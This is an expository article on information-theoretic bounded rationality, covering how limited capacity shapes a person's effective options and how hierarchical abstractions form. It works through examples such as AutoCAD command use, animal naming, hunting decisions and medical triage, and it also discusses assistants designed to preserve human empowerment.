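# Abstraction, chunking and hierarchical bounded rationality in estimating human options

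## What are a person's options, and why does limited capacity change the count?

Bounded rationality is the study of how people choose when they cannot examine everything they could do. Herbert Simon pioneered it in the 1950s. Some researchers in the field use information theory, the mathematics of communication, to measure a person's limits in bits. This gives them a way to count options, which are the outcomes a person could bring about through some action or sequence of actions. A person's effective options are the outcomes they can reliably select given their limits, usually considerably fewer than they could bring about without those limits.

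AutoCAD, a drafting program for architects and engineers, has about 2,000 commands, and any user can run any of them. *CommunityCommands* (Matejka, Li and colleagues, 2009) reports that the largest group of users works with only 31 to 40. In six months of records from 16,000 users, ten commands made up half of everything people did, and a hundred made up 93%.

Other programs show the same pattern. In *Characterizing Large-Scale Use of a Direct Manipulation Application in the Wild*, Lafreniere, Bunt and colleagues (2009) followed 211 regular users of the image editor GIMP and found that they used an average of 34 of its nearly 500 commands, and about nine in any one sitting. Earlier studies they cite reported 50 of 1,307 commands for the Unix command line and 152 of 642 for Microsoft Word. People also differ in which commands they know. The vast majority of GIMP's commands were each used by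 no more than a tenth of the users, so one short list would not describe everybody.

A log of the commands a person uses is not a count of their effective options, since they may know a command but have no need for it. But some commands do seem to go unused because people don't know about them. Li, Matejka and colleagues (2014), in *Deploying CommunityCommands*, released an AutoCAD add-on that suggested commands missing from a user's history, and about 1,100 people installed it. Those who got past its training phase went on to use an average of 21.4 of the suggested commands at least once, and 7.3 of them twenty times. The study had no comparison group, and users may have known some of those commands before installing the add-on. Still, it looks as if many people had useful commands available that they were not in a position to choose.

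### Measuring choice in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so choosing among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits, or 4 bits for 16 options. Someone who can process only 2 bits before acting can reliably select among just 4 of the 16. The other 12 remain physically available, but the person cannot reliably choose any particular one of them.

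Options are rarely equally likely. Entropy extends the measure to uneven probabilities by giving the average uncertainty about which option will occur: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Four equally likely commands have an entropy of 2 bits. If a person uses them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. AutoCAD use is much more uneven. If users chose evenly among 2,000 commands, the entropy would be almost 11 bits per command. But ten commands account for half of all use and a hundred account for 93%, so the entropy is at most about 6.5 bits, the same as an even choice among about 90 commands.

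Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose a driver meets red and green lights equally often. The light and the driver's action share 1 bit if the driver always stops on red and goes on green, but 0 bits if the driver goes whatever the color. When X is the situation and Y is the action, mutual information is called policy complexity, and it is a natural measure of how finely a person adapts their actions to the situation.

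The definition of effective options also needs the word "reliably" because mutual information alone can't distinguish a few certain options from many uncertain ones. Suppose 16 situations each call for a different action. A person with 2 bits of capacity could learn 4 of those actions and get them right every time they aim at one. They could also aim at all 16, hit the right one about 71% of the time, and spread their mistakes evenly over the other 15. Both kinds of behaviour carry 2 bits of mutual information. Whether the second gives the person more options than the first depends on how much reliability matters to them.

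### What it costs to depart from habit

People usually favor some actions before they start thinking about a choice, which the account so far has left out. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) starts from a prior policy, the distribution over actions that a person has before taking the situation or goal into account. Thinking changes this distribution into one that suits the case better, and the size of the change is its information cost.

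The measure of that move is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the new distribution p with the prior q: D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a)/q(a)). It is zero when the two are the same. If a person starts with no leaning among 16 menu items and ends up certain of one, the cost is 4 bits. If habit already gave that item a probability of one half, the cost is 1 bit. If habit gave it one chance in 1,024, the cost is 10 bits, although the click is no harder. (Policy complexity is this same cost averaged over situations, for a person whose prior policy is the best one they could have.)

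To interpret these numbers, suppose a person lets actions come to mind as habit supplies them and rejects each one until something suitable turns up. Genewein and colleagues show that the average number of tries is at least two raised to the power of the information cost in bits. A 1-bit departure from habit therefore takes at least 2 tries on average, and a 4-bit departure at least 16. This is a model of mental effort, and the measure can be useful even if people don't search their memory in exactly this way.

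The models use a single parameter, the inverse temperature β, to set how much information a decision maker will process per unit of utility gained. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to them. At β = 0, they do not deliberate and act from the prior policy. In the limit as β goes to infinity, they always make the best choice.

Suppose a person faces two buttons, one worth 1 unit of utility and the other worth nothing, and has no leaning towards either. Under the optimal limited policy that Genewein and colleagues derive, the person behaves as follows:

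| β | Chance of pressing the better button | Information cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits |
| no limit | 100% | 1 bit |

Raising reliability from 95% to 100% takes more than a quarter of the one bit needed for certainty, so a person with limited capacity has good reason to accept some mistakes.

### Empowerment and the unlimited actor

The best-known measure of options in information theory leaves all of these costs out. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, asked how much control an agent has over what it will later perceive. They treated the world as a communication channel, with actions as the signal going in and the later state, as the agent's sensors register it, as the signal coming out. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information it could carry:

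Empowerment = max I(A;S′), with the maximum taken over all distributions p(a) of actions.

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions and S′ is the state that follows. Sixteen buttons that open sixteen different doors give 4 bits of empowerment. If the buttons instead form eight pairs, and either button in a pair opens the same door, there are only eight results and empowerment is 3 bits. If the doors open at random whichever button a person presses, empowerment is zero. This measure already improves on a list of actions because actions with the same effect count once. For example, turning a page with the left hand or the right is one option if all that matters is which page is showing.

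Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions of a given length, and their formula takes the maximum over all possible ways of choosing among those sequences. It includes no prior policy, no penalty for departing from one, and no β. That was reasonable for their purpose, which was to ask how well an agent's sensors and means of acting fit each other and the surroundings, but it is less reasonable for a person at a keyboard, whose capacity is limited. If every AutoCAD command led to a different drawing, a user's empowerment over a single step would be almost 11 bits. Over two steps it could reach nearly 22 bits, or four million pairs of commands. A user who can draw on only 32 commands has at most 5 bits for one step and 10 for two, or 1,024 pairs, and even this assumes that they can keep all those pairs distinct in memory.

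Empowerment can overestimate the information that a person's actions carry into the world, sometimes by a lot, but it can never underestimate it. This is because empowerment is a maximum over distributions of actions, and whatever a real person does is one of those distributions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a version of this for a person who watches the results and adjusts as they go. They also point out that the maximising distribution is used only to score a situation, not to predict what the person will do.

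### Why the count matters for an AI assistant

Researchers have begun to build AI systems whose objective is to preserve or increase a person's options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains that this approach is attractive because the assistant can help without having to work out what the person wants. For example, the coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) fills in predictable text and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. How well such an assistant works depends on how accurately it estimates the person's options.

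The person with 16 buttons and 2 bits of capacity can reliably select among 4 outcomes. If an assistant adds 48 new buttons, each with its own effect, the person's empowerment rises from 4 bits to 6, but they can still reliably select among only 4 outcomes. With the original 16 buttons, clearer labels that let the person use 3 bits would double their effective options to 8. Empowerment would stay at 4 bits, so an assistant that maximizes it would have no reason to improve the labels. The opposite mistake, underestimating capacity, is at least as worrying. If an assistant assumes 2 bits for a person who has 4, it can remove 12 of the 16 buttons and measure no loss in effective options.

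Heitzig and Potham (2026) make the first of these points against empowerment in general in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They argue that a robot that maximised empowerment would present people with as many options as possible. Their alternative measure of power includes a model of how the human behaves. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) likewise bases its predictions of how a user will respond to an assistant on the Kullback-Leibler model of limited choice.

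A model of the person can be wrong too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees hold for the real human only as far as the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour makes an assistant's policy look better than it is.

An estimate of a person's options can also be wrong because it counts options the person doesn't want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with an assistant, seven switches, three time steps and a person who has one of four possible goals. If the assistant leaves the switches free and blocks the goals, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but cannot attain any goal. If it freezes the switches and unblocks the goals, empowerment drops to about 3.7 bits, but the person can attain all four. Greater mental capacity would not make the switches useful to the person, so correcting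 for human limits would not fix this part of the count.

### Abstractions, chunks, macros and menus

People face more possibilities than they can process, so they don't treat each one separately. An abstraction is a group of situations or actions that a decision maker treats alike. For example, a cook who is equally happy to use penne or fusilli has grouped them as "short pasta". A chunk is a sequence of actions that a person has learned to run as one unit, such as tying a shoelace.

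Tools can also group actions, through macros. A macro is a sequence of actions that a tool or assistant carries out on a single command. Autodesk's AutoCAD suggests macros to its users, including one that replaces the separate commands Move, Copy and Rotate. A person stores chunks in memory, while a tool stores macros, so someone who switches programs keeps their chunks but may well lose their macros. A menu is the set of choices shown to a person, either as a flat list or in groups, as when a restaurant lists its starters, mains and desserts separately.

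Choosing an option that habit already favours may take 1 bit of information, while choosing a strange one may take 10. This suggests that an estimate of a person's options should treat familiar ones as using less of their limited capacity. But habits change, and an estimate that follows them closely could put almost no value on an unfamiliar option that the person would badly need one day.

It is also unclear whether an AI assistant can increase a person's effective options by structuring their choices with menus, groups or macros. Choosing one of sixteen equally likely items from a flat list takes 4 bits. Sorting them into four groups of four leaves the total unchanged, because choosing the group takes 2 bits and choosing the item takes 2 more. Any benefit from grouping must therefore come from something other than a reduction in bits.

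## Why does limited capacity lead to grouping?

Grouping reduces the information a person needs when they respond to everything in a group the same way. For example, a driver who brakes for any animal on the road doesn't need to tell a dog from a fox. Sorting sixteen items into four groups saves no information if the person still has to pick out one exact item.

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, argue that abstractions arise from this saving. In their model, people group cases because they lack the capacity to tell them apart. They may be short of time or memory, but noisy senses or too few examples have the same effect. Researchers have traditionally treated abstraction instead as extra work, in which a mind or a program compares cases and removes irrelevant detail.

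The smallest example has two tasks that come up equally often. Each task has a specialist action that earns 1 point in that task and nothing in the other. A compromise action earns 0.7 points in both. A person who can always tell which task they face should use the matching specialist action and earn 1 point every time. A person who can't tell at all should always use the compromise, since a specialist action chosen blindly earns only 0.5 points on average. Always using the compromise is an abstraction because it treats the two tasks alike.

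Most people are somewhere between those extremes. To say when they should group, the model needs a price for information.

### Deriving the trade-off

Write w for a situation, p(w) for how often it comes up, a for an action and U(w,a) for the utility of that action in that situation. A policy p(a|w) gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose for now that the person has a fixed prior policy q(a). In situation w they want the policy that maximizes

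Σ p(a|w) U(w,a) − (1/β) D(p(a|w)‖q),

where the sum runs over actions. This is expected utility minus the information cost, which the price 1/β converts into units of utility. The algebra is simpler with natural logarithms, so information here comes in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits, and β is in nats per unit of utility.

Now define a candidate policy:

r(a|w) = q(a) e^(βU(w,a)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ q(a) e^(βU(w,a)).

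Dividing by Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for U and putting the result back into the objective turns it into

(1/β) ln Z(w) − (1/β) D(p(a|w)‖r(a|w)).

A divergence is never negative, and choosing r makes it zero, so r is the best policy. Researchers call the value it achieves, (1/β) ln Z(w), the free energy, a term from physics. A person with limited capacity starts with the habitual probability of each action and multiplies it by e^(βU). This favors good actions over bad ones, more strongly when β is high.

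Habits can adapt too. Averaged over situations, the information cost equals I(W;A) + D(p(a)‖q), where p(a) is the person's average policy, meaning how often they take each action overall. Only the divergence depends on q, and it vanishes when q equals p(a). The cheapest prior policy is therefore the person's own average behaviour. The objective becomes expected utility minus I(W;A)/β, and the solution is a pair of equations:

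p(a|w) = p(a) e^(βU(w,a)) / Z(w)

p(a) = Σ p(w) p(a|w), summed over situations.

This is the same mathematics as rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's account of how far a message can be compressed when some error is tolerable, with lost utility in place of error. The model penalizes departing from a habit but, as Genewein and Braun point out, leaves out the effort of finding the best habit. It therefore suits people with settled routines better than people who are new to a job.

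### Solving it by repetition

Solving either of the two equations requires the solution to the other. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm therefore starts with a guess for the average policy, computes the response to each situation, averages those responses into a new average policy, and repeats.

If the compromise and the two specialist actions start at one third each in the two tasks at β = 1, one round raises the compromise to 35.1%, and another raises it to 37.0%. Every round multiplies its odds against the specialist actions by the same factor, 2e^(0.7β) / (e^β + 1), which is 1.083 here. The compromise reaches 99% after about 66 rounds and approaches 100% in the limit. At β = 2 the factor is 0.967, so the probability of the compromise approaches zero instead. The factor falls below 1 at β ≈ 1.8, which agrees with the switch that Genewein and Braun found in their simulation.

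For this one-level problem, the iteration always converges to the best policy if the starting guess includes every action the solution needs, but it can take a long time. At β = 1.7, the compromise needs about 340 rounds to reach 99%. In *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems*, Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021) prove that the algorithm slows down near values of β where the set of actions in use changes. Their proof covers changes in which an action comes into use gradually. The two-task switch is sudden, so the proof doesn't cover it, although the iteration slows down similarly in the calculations.

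Agmon and colleagues also explain that an action with zero probability stays at zero however many rounds the algorithm runs, because each round only multiplies the action's current probability. If the action is instead given a tiny probability, that probability shrinks back to zero below the critical β, but above it grows until the action becomes part of the solution. In their example with four possible responses, one more response comes into use at each of three critical values, and the number of rounds needed rises about tenfold near each.

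This matters for estimating a person's options from behaviour. If a person never uses an action, we can't tell from the record whether they are close to using it or very far from it.

### What extra capacity buys

A person with β near zero acts from habit in every situation, but the habit has adapted, so in the two-task example they use the compromise and earn 0.7. When β is very high and several actions are equally good, the person prefers those that also work in other situations, because this uses less information without reducing utility.

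The rate-utility curve shows the highest expected utility that a person can reach with a given amount of information. A policy below the curve wastes capacity. The slope at any point is 1/β per nat, which is the penalty on information that would exactly cancel the gain from using slightly more.

In the two-task example, the curve starts at 0.7 points with no information and reaches 0.86 points at 0.41 bits. Between those two points the curve is a straight line, along which the person uses the compromise on some occasions and the specialist actions on others. At 0.41 bits the person no longer uses the compromise and picks the right specialist action 86% of the time. The remaining 0.59 bits raise the payoff from 0.86 to 1.

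The curve also shows that the value of the compromise action depends on a person's capacity. Without that action, a person with no information would earn 0.5 instead of 0.7, while a person with one full bit of information would lose nothing. An option that looks redundant to someone with unlimited capacity can therefore be the most useful one for someone with limited capacity.

### Levels of abstraction in a recommender system

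Genewein and colleagues use a larger example to show that one problem can have several levels of abstraction. A shop's recommender system suggests another product based on which of 13 items a customer has bought. Each item has at least one ideal companion, such as a laptop sleeve for a laptop, and suggesting it earns 3 units of utility. Suggesting the best-seller of the right category, such as computers, earns 2.2, and that of the right super-category, either electronics or food, earns 1.6.

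At β = 1.3 the system lacks the capacity to choose the ideal companion for most items, so it suggests the category best-seller for every item in a category. The two options have similar free energies. For a category of three ordinary items, such as computers, the category best-seller gives Z in proportion to e^(2.2β), while the three ideal companions give (e^(3β) + 2)/3. These are equal at β ≈ 1.33, so at a slightly higher β the system would stop grouping the three items.

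The exceptions at β = 1.3 are the last three items on the list: baking soda, baker's yeast and muffin cups. Flour is an ideal companion for both yeast and muffin cups, so this specific suggestion can cover two situations and requires less information than most.

As β rises from zero, the system passes through plateaus separated by sharp transitions. On each plateau, it uses the same set of suggestions, and their entropy, H(A), stays mostly flat. The system uses extra capacity to match these suggestions to purchases more reliably. At a transition, the set changes. If all items sell equally often, the system suggests the food best-seller to everybody until β reaches about 0.1, when it gradually starts suggesting the electronics best-seller as well. At about 0.97, electronics splits abruptly into computers and small appliances.

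The groups come from the utility function. The model contains no measure of how alike two items look, and Genewein and colleagues stress that the groups don't come from clustering the items afterwards. For example, pancake mix is a baking product, but they gave it the same utility with the fruit best-seller as with the baking one. At β = 1.3, the other baking items have their own specific suggestions, so the model no longer suggests the baking best-seller, and pancake mix joins grapes, strawberries and limes.

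### How precisely should you name an animal?

*Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun, 2019) describes a guessing game simple enough to solve by hand. A player sees one of 12 equally likely animals, two each of cats, dogs, snakes, lizards, frogs and salamanders. Naming the exact specimen (such as a Rottweiler) pays $1, naming the category (dog) pays $0.80, and naming the super-category (mammal) pays $0.60. A wrong answer pays nothing. The researchers also tested people on a version with ellipses instead of animals.

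There are 21 possible answers, but the symmetry of the game reduces the problem to a choice among three levels. At a level with N names that pay u each, the best habit is to favor all N equally. One name is right and the other N − 1 earn nothing, so

Z = (e^(βu) + N − 1) / N.

The level with the highest Z also has the highest free energy, and the player should use it. Super-categories and categories tie when

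(e^(0.6β) + 2)/3 = (e^(0.8β) + 5)/6,

which simplifies to 2e^(0.6β) = e^(0.8β) + 1 and gives β ≈ 3.05 nats per dollar. Categories and specimens tie when 2e^(0.8β) = e^β + 1, at β ≈ 3.28. The player should name super-categories below 3.05, specimens above 3.28, and categories only in the narrow band between.

At a tie, any mixture of the two levels is equally good. A player whose capacity falls between what the two levels require can therefore alternate between them. In terms of information, the best policies are as follows:

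| Information available | What the best policy names | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.54 bits | super-categories | $0.20 to $0.45 |
| 0.54 to 0.99 bits | super-categories and categories | $0.45 to $0.56 |
| 0.99 to 1.13 bits | categories | $0.56 to $0.59 |
| 1.13 to 1.70 bits | categories and specimens | $0.59 to $0.71 |
| 1.70 to 3.58 bits | specimens | $0.71 to $1.00 |

Telling six categories apart without error takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. As the last rows show, the best policy at that capacity in Lindig-León and colleagues' model is to name specimens, which gets them right about 87% of the time and earns $0.87. This contradicts their introduction to the game, where they say that a player with 2.6 bits would do better to name categories for $0.80 than to guess exact names for an average of $0.50.

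The two figures for specimens differ because the players use their information differently. The player who earns $0.50 has ruled out ten of the twelve animals with certainty and has to guess between the last two. The player who earns $0.87 accepts a chance of just over 1% of giving each of the eleven wrong names. This makes sense because calling a Rottweiler a python loses no more money than calling it a German Shepherd. Perfect accuracy is also an inefficient use of capacity for super-categories. It takes 1.58 bits and earns $0.60, while the best mixture at that capacity earns about $0.68.

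However, the 87% is a ceiling calculated for players who can choose which information to take in, and some can't. A person who has learned to recognize dogs but not breeds would have to guess between the two dogs, so $0.50 is the right comparison for that person. Mutual information is also only a lower bound on the processing that any real mind or machine would need, as Genewein and colleagues note.

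Small changes in the payments can move the boundaries a long way. If a correct category paid $0.90 instead of $0.80, naming only categories would be best from 0.33 bits to 2.48 bits, even with the same animals and player. So a person who says "dog" may lack capacity, or may just gain little from being more exact.

The number of effective options again depends on the reliability required. With 2.6 bits, a player can select any of six categories with certainty or any of twelve specimens with 87% reliability.

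### Grouping situations and grouping actions

So far the groups have consisted of situations, as when a player gives the same answer to a Rottweiler and a German Shepherd. People also group actions, by treating several of them as interchangeable. Genewein and Braun have an example in which both happen. An actor colors squares black on a three-by-three grid, and the payment depends on which of three tasks is current:

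- The "gap" task pays a point per black square, but only if one row and one column are entirely white.
- The "four" task pays 4 points for exactly four black squares and nothing otherwise.
- The "even" task pays a point per black square if their number is even.

At β = 10 the actor earns the most possible in all three tasks but behaves identically in the gap and four tasks. There are 126 ways to color exactly four squares, and only nine of them also leave a row and a column white. In both tasks the actor uses only those nine, although the other 117 would earn just as much in the four task. Grouping the two tasks saves information without losing any utility. At β = 0.1 the actor groups the even task with them too. This lowers utility, because the shared patterns earn only 4 points in the even task, where the maximum is 8.

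The nine patterns also form a group of actions. The actor produces one of them at random, each with equal probability. The actor's behaviour therefore has log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, of variety within each of these tasks, but this variety does not depend on the situation and uses none of the actor's limited capacity in the model. An observer who counted distinct patterns would find nine options, although the actor does not choose among them.

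The two kinds of grouping affect an estimate of options differently. Someone who groups situations can't fit their response to each one, so they may miss outcomes that they would have preferred. Someone who groups actions still gets an outcome they are happy with, but they don't control which one. If the difference between the nine patterns began to matter, they would have to spend information to choose among them. (A person can also choose a group of actions and then an action within it, possibly at a different price for each step.)

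### Perception that fits the available actions

The one-level model has a single price for everything between a situation and an action. A person has to perceive the situation before acting on it, though, and either step can be the bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues put the two in series. The situation W produces a percept X, which is the person's internal impression of it, and the action A depends only on the percept. The objective is to maximize

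expected utility − I(W;X)/β₁ − I(X;A)/β₂,

where β₁ sets the price of perceiving and β₂ the price of acting on what is perceived. The action step has the same form as before, except that it uses the average utility over all the situations that could have produced the percept. The best perception is

p(x|w) ∝ p(x) e^(β₁F(w,x)).

F(w,x) is the expected utility of acting on percept x in situation w, minus the information cost of that action. It replaces the utility term from the one-level model. A percept is good to the extent that it leads to actions with high utility and low information cost, so accuracy has no value in itself.

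Their example is a hunting animal that meets nine other species. Three are small, three are medium-sized, and three are large enough to eat it. The hunter can sneak up, lie in ambush, or flee. Sneaking up works best on small prey, and ambush works better on medium prey. The hunter also has a special way of sneaking up on each small species and special ambushes for the medium species, but according to the accompanying notebook, *Serial information processing*, the special ambushes are no better than the general one.

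Zeming, in *Multi-channel-RD*, a replication in Python, gives numerical payoffs for the example. Fleeing from a large animal is worth 5, sneaking up on a small one 3, or 3.5 with the right special method, and ambushing any prey 2.3. (Zeming's payoffs for the special ambushes differ from the original description, so the sums below leave those out.) If the nine kinds are equally common, each further distinction adds less than the one before:

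| What the hunter tells apart | Information | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, so it always flees | 0 bits | 2.00 |
| predators and prey | 0.92 bits | 3.20 |
| small, medium and large animals | 1.58 bits | 3.43 |
| each small species, medium animals and large animals | 2.11 bits | 3.60 |

Each bit of information the hunter uses carries a penalty in both perception and action. Suppose that β₁ is 8 and β₂ is 10, this time in bits per unit of utility. The penalty per bit is then 1/8 + 1/10, or 0.225 units, and every distinction in the table is worth making. Telling the small species apart, for example, adds 0.17 units and carries a penalty of 0.12. If β₂ falls to 1, the penalty per bit rises to 1.125 units. Telling predators from prey is still worthwhile, because it adds 1.2 units and the penalty is 1.03. Separating small prey from medium prey would add only 0.23 units with a penalty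 of 0.75, so the hunter should ambush them all.

The simulations by Genewein and colleagues show the same pattern. When the penalty on processing information was low for both perception and action, the best percepts used about 2 bits, mostly to distinguish the small species from one another and the medium animals from the large ones. When the researchers raised the penalty for action alone, the best percepts distinguished only predators from prey. The same happened when the penalty was high for perception and low for action.

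The researchers compared these percepts with a conventional sensor that measures an animal's size with some random error. At about 2 bits, the sensor led to lower payoffs because it used some of its information to distinguish between large animals of different sizes, all of which the hunter should flee from. When action was expensive, the two kinds of perception led to similar payoffs, but the sensor used much more information.

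These results are less secure than those of the one-level model. The iteration hasn't been proven to find the best solution when there are two steps, and the researchers found that the answer sometimes depended on the starting guess. The sums above don't depend on the iteration, although they cover only error-free groupings, not blurred ones. They support the same conclusion, that better perception is of little use to someone who can't act on the difference.

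The notebook also has a second set of payoffs for the same nine kinds of animal. The hunter is now looking for a mate, is itself of size 6, and can display or flee. It should display to an animal of size 8, which is a potential mate, and flee from one of size 7, which is a stronger rival. An animal of size 6 is an equal rival that a display may drive away, while fleeing would greatly reduce the hunter's chance of mating. If displaying is the better response to the equal rival, a hunter with little capacity should group sizes 6 and 8 and keep size 7 apart, although 7 lies between them. An observer who assumed the hunter groups animals of similar size would infer the wrong abstractions.

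## Does a hierarchy save information, or only move the work?

The hunter in the last example acts only on its percept, so any detail that perception drops is lost for good. Many decisions allow a second look. A general practitioner decides that a patient needs a heart specialist, and the specialist examines the patient again before choosing a treatment. Genewein and colleagues model this kind of decision as a two-level hierarchy with three parts:

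- The selector, p(x|w), gives the probability of choosing group x in situation w. This is the general practitioner's referral.
- The stored models, p(a|x), give the usual probability of each action within each group. They serve as prior policies for the second step, like the treatments that a heart specialist normally considers.
- The final choice, p(a|w,x), adjusts the stored model to the particular situation, as the specialist does after an examination.

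### The objective and its solution

The hierarchy should maximize

expected utility − I(W;X)/β₁ − I(W;A|X)/β₃.

I(W;X) is the information used to choose a group. I(W;A|X) is the average further information used to choose an action once the group is known. Each has its own price, 1/β₁ for the first step and 1/β₃ for the second. The best solution satisfies four equations:

p(x|w) = p(x) e^(β₁F(w,x)) / Z(w)

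p(x) = Σ p(w) p(x|w), summed over situations

p(a|w,x) = p(a|x) e^(β₃U(w,a)) / Z(w,x)

p(a|x) = Σ p(w|x) p(a|w,x), summed over situations.

In the first equation, F(w,x) is again expected utility minus information cost, but the cost is now measured from the group's stored model. The selector therefore favors groups whose usual actions are already close to what works in the situation. The second equation sets the selector's prior to the overall frequency of each group. The third is the one-level rule with the group's own habit in place of a general one. In the fourth, the best stored model for a group is the average of the final choices in the situations assigned to it.

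The researchers again solved the equations iteratively and, as in the hunter example, had no proof that this finds the best solution. If all the stored models start out identical, no group suits a situation better than any other, so the selector never learns to distinguish them and the models stay identical. The researchers also found that when the second step was slightly less demanding than the first, the iteration settled on a hierarchy that used both, although the second step alone would have been better. A hierarchy that appears in a simulation may therefore not be the best arrangement.

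### Two levels at the same price

The chain rule for mutual information shows what the extra level costs:

I(W;X) + I(W;A|X) = I(W;X,A) = I(W;A) + I(W;X|A).

The left side is the information that the two steps use. On the right, I(W;A) is the information a one-level decision maker would need for the same behaviour. The other term, I(W;X|A), is the information the group provides about the situation beyond what the action provides, and it is never negative. So if both steps have the same penalty per bit of information and neither has a capacity limit, the total penalty is at least as large with two levels as with one.

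A hierarchy uses more information than a direct choice when its grouping makes distinctions that don't affect the action. Suppose a clinic sends half its patients to one doctor and half to another, depending on their symptoms, and both doctors prescribe the same drug to everybody. The sorting uses 1 bit but doesn't affect anyone's prescription. If the groups have no actions in common, the extra term is zero and the hierarchy uses the same amount of information as a direct choice.

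When one step takes less effort than the other to process the same amount of information, it should do all the work if it can. If the second step takes less effort, the selector is useless. If the first step does, it is best to have enough groups that each needs only one action, which leaves nothing for the second step to decide. Using both steps is worthwhile only if the first takes less effort but has too few groups to determine the action alone. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether this is a fundamental condition for hierarchies or whether other arguments also support them.

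### Six conditions and units that are too small

Their medical example has one heart disease and two lung diseases, each with two types. Each of the six types has its own best treatment, and each disease also has a less effective general treatment. If all six types are equally common, giving every patient the best treatment takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information per patient.

Suppose a large unit, either a person or a machine, can do this at 10 bits per unit of utility. It then uses 0.26 units of utility per patient to process the information. Smaller units process 15 bits per unit of utility, but none can process more than 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). If patients benefited only from the exact treatment, a small unit working alone could treat at most 84% of them correctly.

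Two stages of small units can treat everyone correctly. The first stage uses 1.58 bits to identify the disease, and the second uses 1 bit to identify the type. The total is still 2.6 bits, but the cost falls to 0.17 units because each bit is cheaper. At 10 bits per unit of utility, the two stages would cost exactly as much as the large unit. (The researchers made the second stage very slightly more expensive than the first, at 14.999 bits per unit, to give the model a reason to use the first stage fully. When they allowed six groups instead of three, the first stage did all the work.)

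The saving also depends on stored models taking no effort to load. Genewein and colleagues' more general version of the model adds a third deduction, 1/β₂ units of utility for each bit of I(X;A), the information needed to move from the overall habit to the stored model for a group. This deduction could represent the effort of recalling that model from memory. In the medical example, I(X;A) is another 1.58 bits. If all three steps handled 10 bits per unit of utility, the hierarchy would use 0.42 units of utility, far more than the large unit would. Even with the more efficient small units, this hierarchy beats the large unit only if β₂ is above about 18 bits per unit of utility, so loading would have to use less utility per bit than either other step.

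### When heart disease becomes more common

In another version of the example, the first stage is an automated test and the second is a set of specialists, and neither can process much information. The system can't give everyone the exact treatment. It gives heart patients priority, because the general heart treatment works less well than the general lung treatments.

When all six types are equally common, the best automated test distinguishes between heart disease, lung disease A and lung disease B. The heart specialist then works out which type of heart disease a patient has, and lung patients get the general treatment for their disease. When heart disease is more common, the best test instead distinguishes between the two types of heart disease and puts all lung patients in one group. The lung specialist then tells disease A from disease B.

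Patients receive the same four treatments in both cases, so only the division of labor has changed. The reason is visible if we assume that nobody makes mistakes, that the two lung diseases are equally common, and that the two types of heart disease are too:

| Share of patients with heart disease | Groups in the first stage | First stage | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | heart, lung A, lung B | 1.58 bits | 0.33 bits |
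| one third | heart type 1, heart type 2, lung | 1.25 bits | 0.67 bits |
| two thirds | heart, lung A, lung B | 1.25 bits | 0.67 bits |
| two thirds | heart type 1, heart type 2, lung | 1.58 bits | 0.33 bits |

The total is 1.92 bits in every row. The automated test is cheaper than the specialists, so the better grouping leaves the specialists less to do. The better grouping changes when half the patients have heart disease. A person's groups could change in the same way after they start a new job or move to a new city, even if their capacity and preferences stay the same.

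### Larger systems of limited units

Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, extend the model to any number of steps and give every unit its own capacity limit. In their version, a unit can receive two kinds of signal from earlier units. One is an input, which uses capacity to process. The other selects the stored prior the unit starts from and uses no capacity. They solve the model by improving one unit's policy at a time. This method always converges, but it may reach only a local optimum, where no single change improves the solution although a different arrangement would be better.

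They also define specialization as 1 − H(p)/log N, where p is a unit's prior over its N possible responses. A unit with a uniform prior scores 0, and one that always gives the same response scores 1.

Their main example is a call center that receives 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics with two subtopics each and four kinds of call in every subtopic. The ideal answer earns 1 point, another answer from the same subtopic earns 0.85, one from the topic's other subtopic earns 0.7, and one from the wrong topic earns nothing. Always giving the ideal answer takes 4.6 bits. But identifying the topic takes only 1.58 bits and raises the average score from 0.26 to 0.79 points, even if the answer is chosen at random within the topic.

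The center has one unit with 1.6 bits of capacity and nine with 0.1 bits. In a three-stage hierarchy, the strong unit sorts calls into three topics, three weak units direct them to a subtopic, and the last six units each specialize in four answers, which gives them a specialization of 0.56. The hierarchy works less well when its first unit is weaker. If the first unit has 1 bit and the second has 0.5, having these two sort calls independently works better than the hierarchy, because the first can no longer reliably tell the three topics apart.

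Gottwald and Braun then compared arrangements of up to ten units across 12 utility functions and 148 sets of capacity limits. The six best on average were all hierarchies, although the top arrangements performed similarly. The worst were those in which the final units could not observe the situation directly. When one unit was much stronger than the others, letting it do everything alone also worked well. This fits the medical example, where the hierarchy was useful because the cheap units had little capacity.

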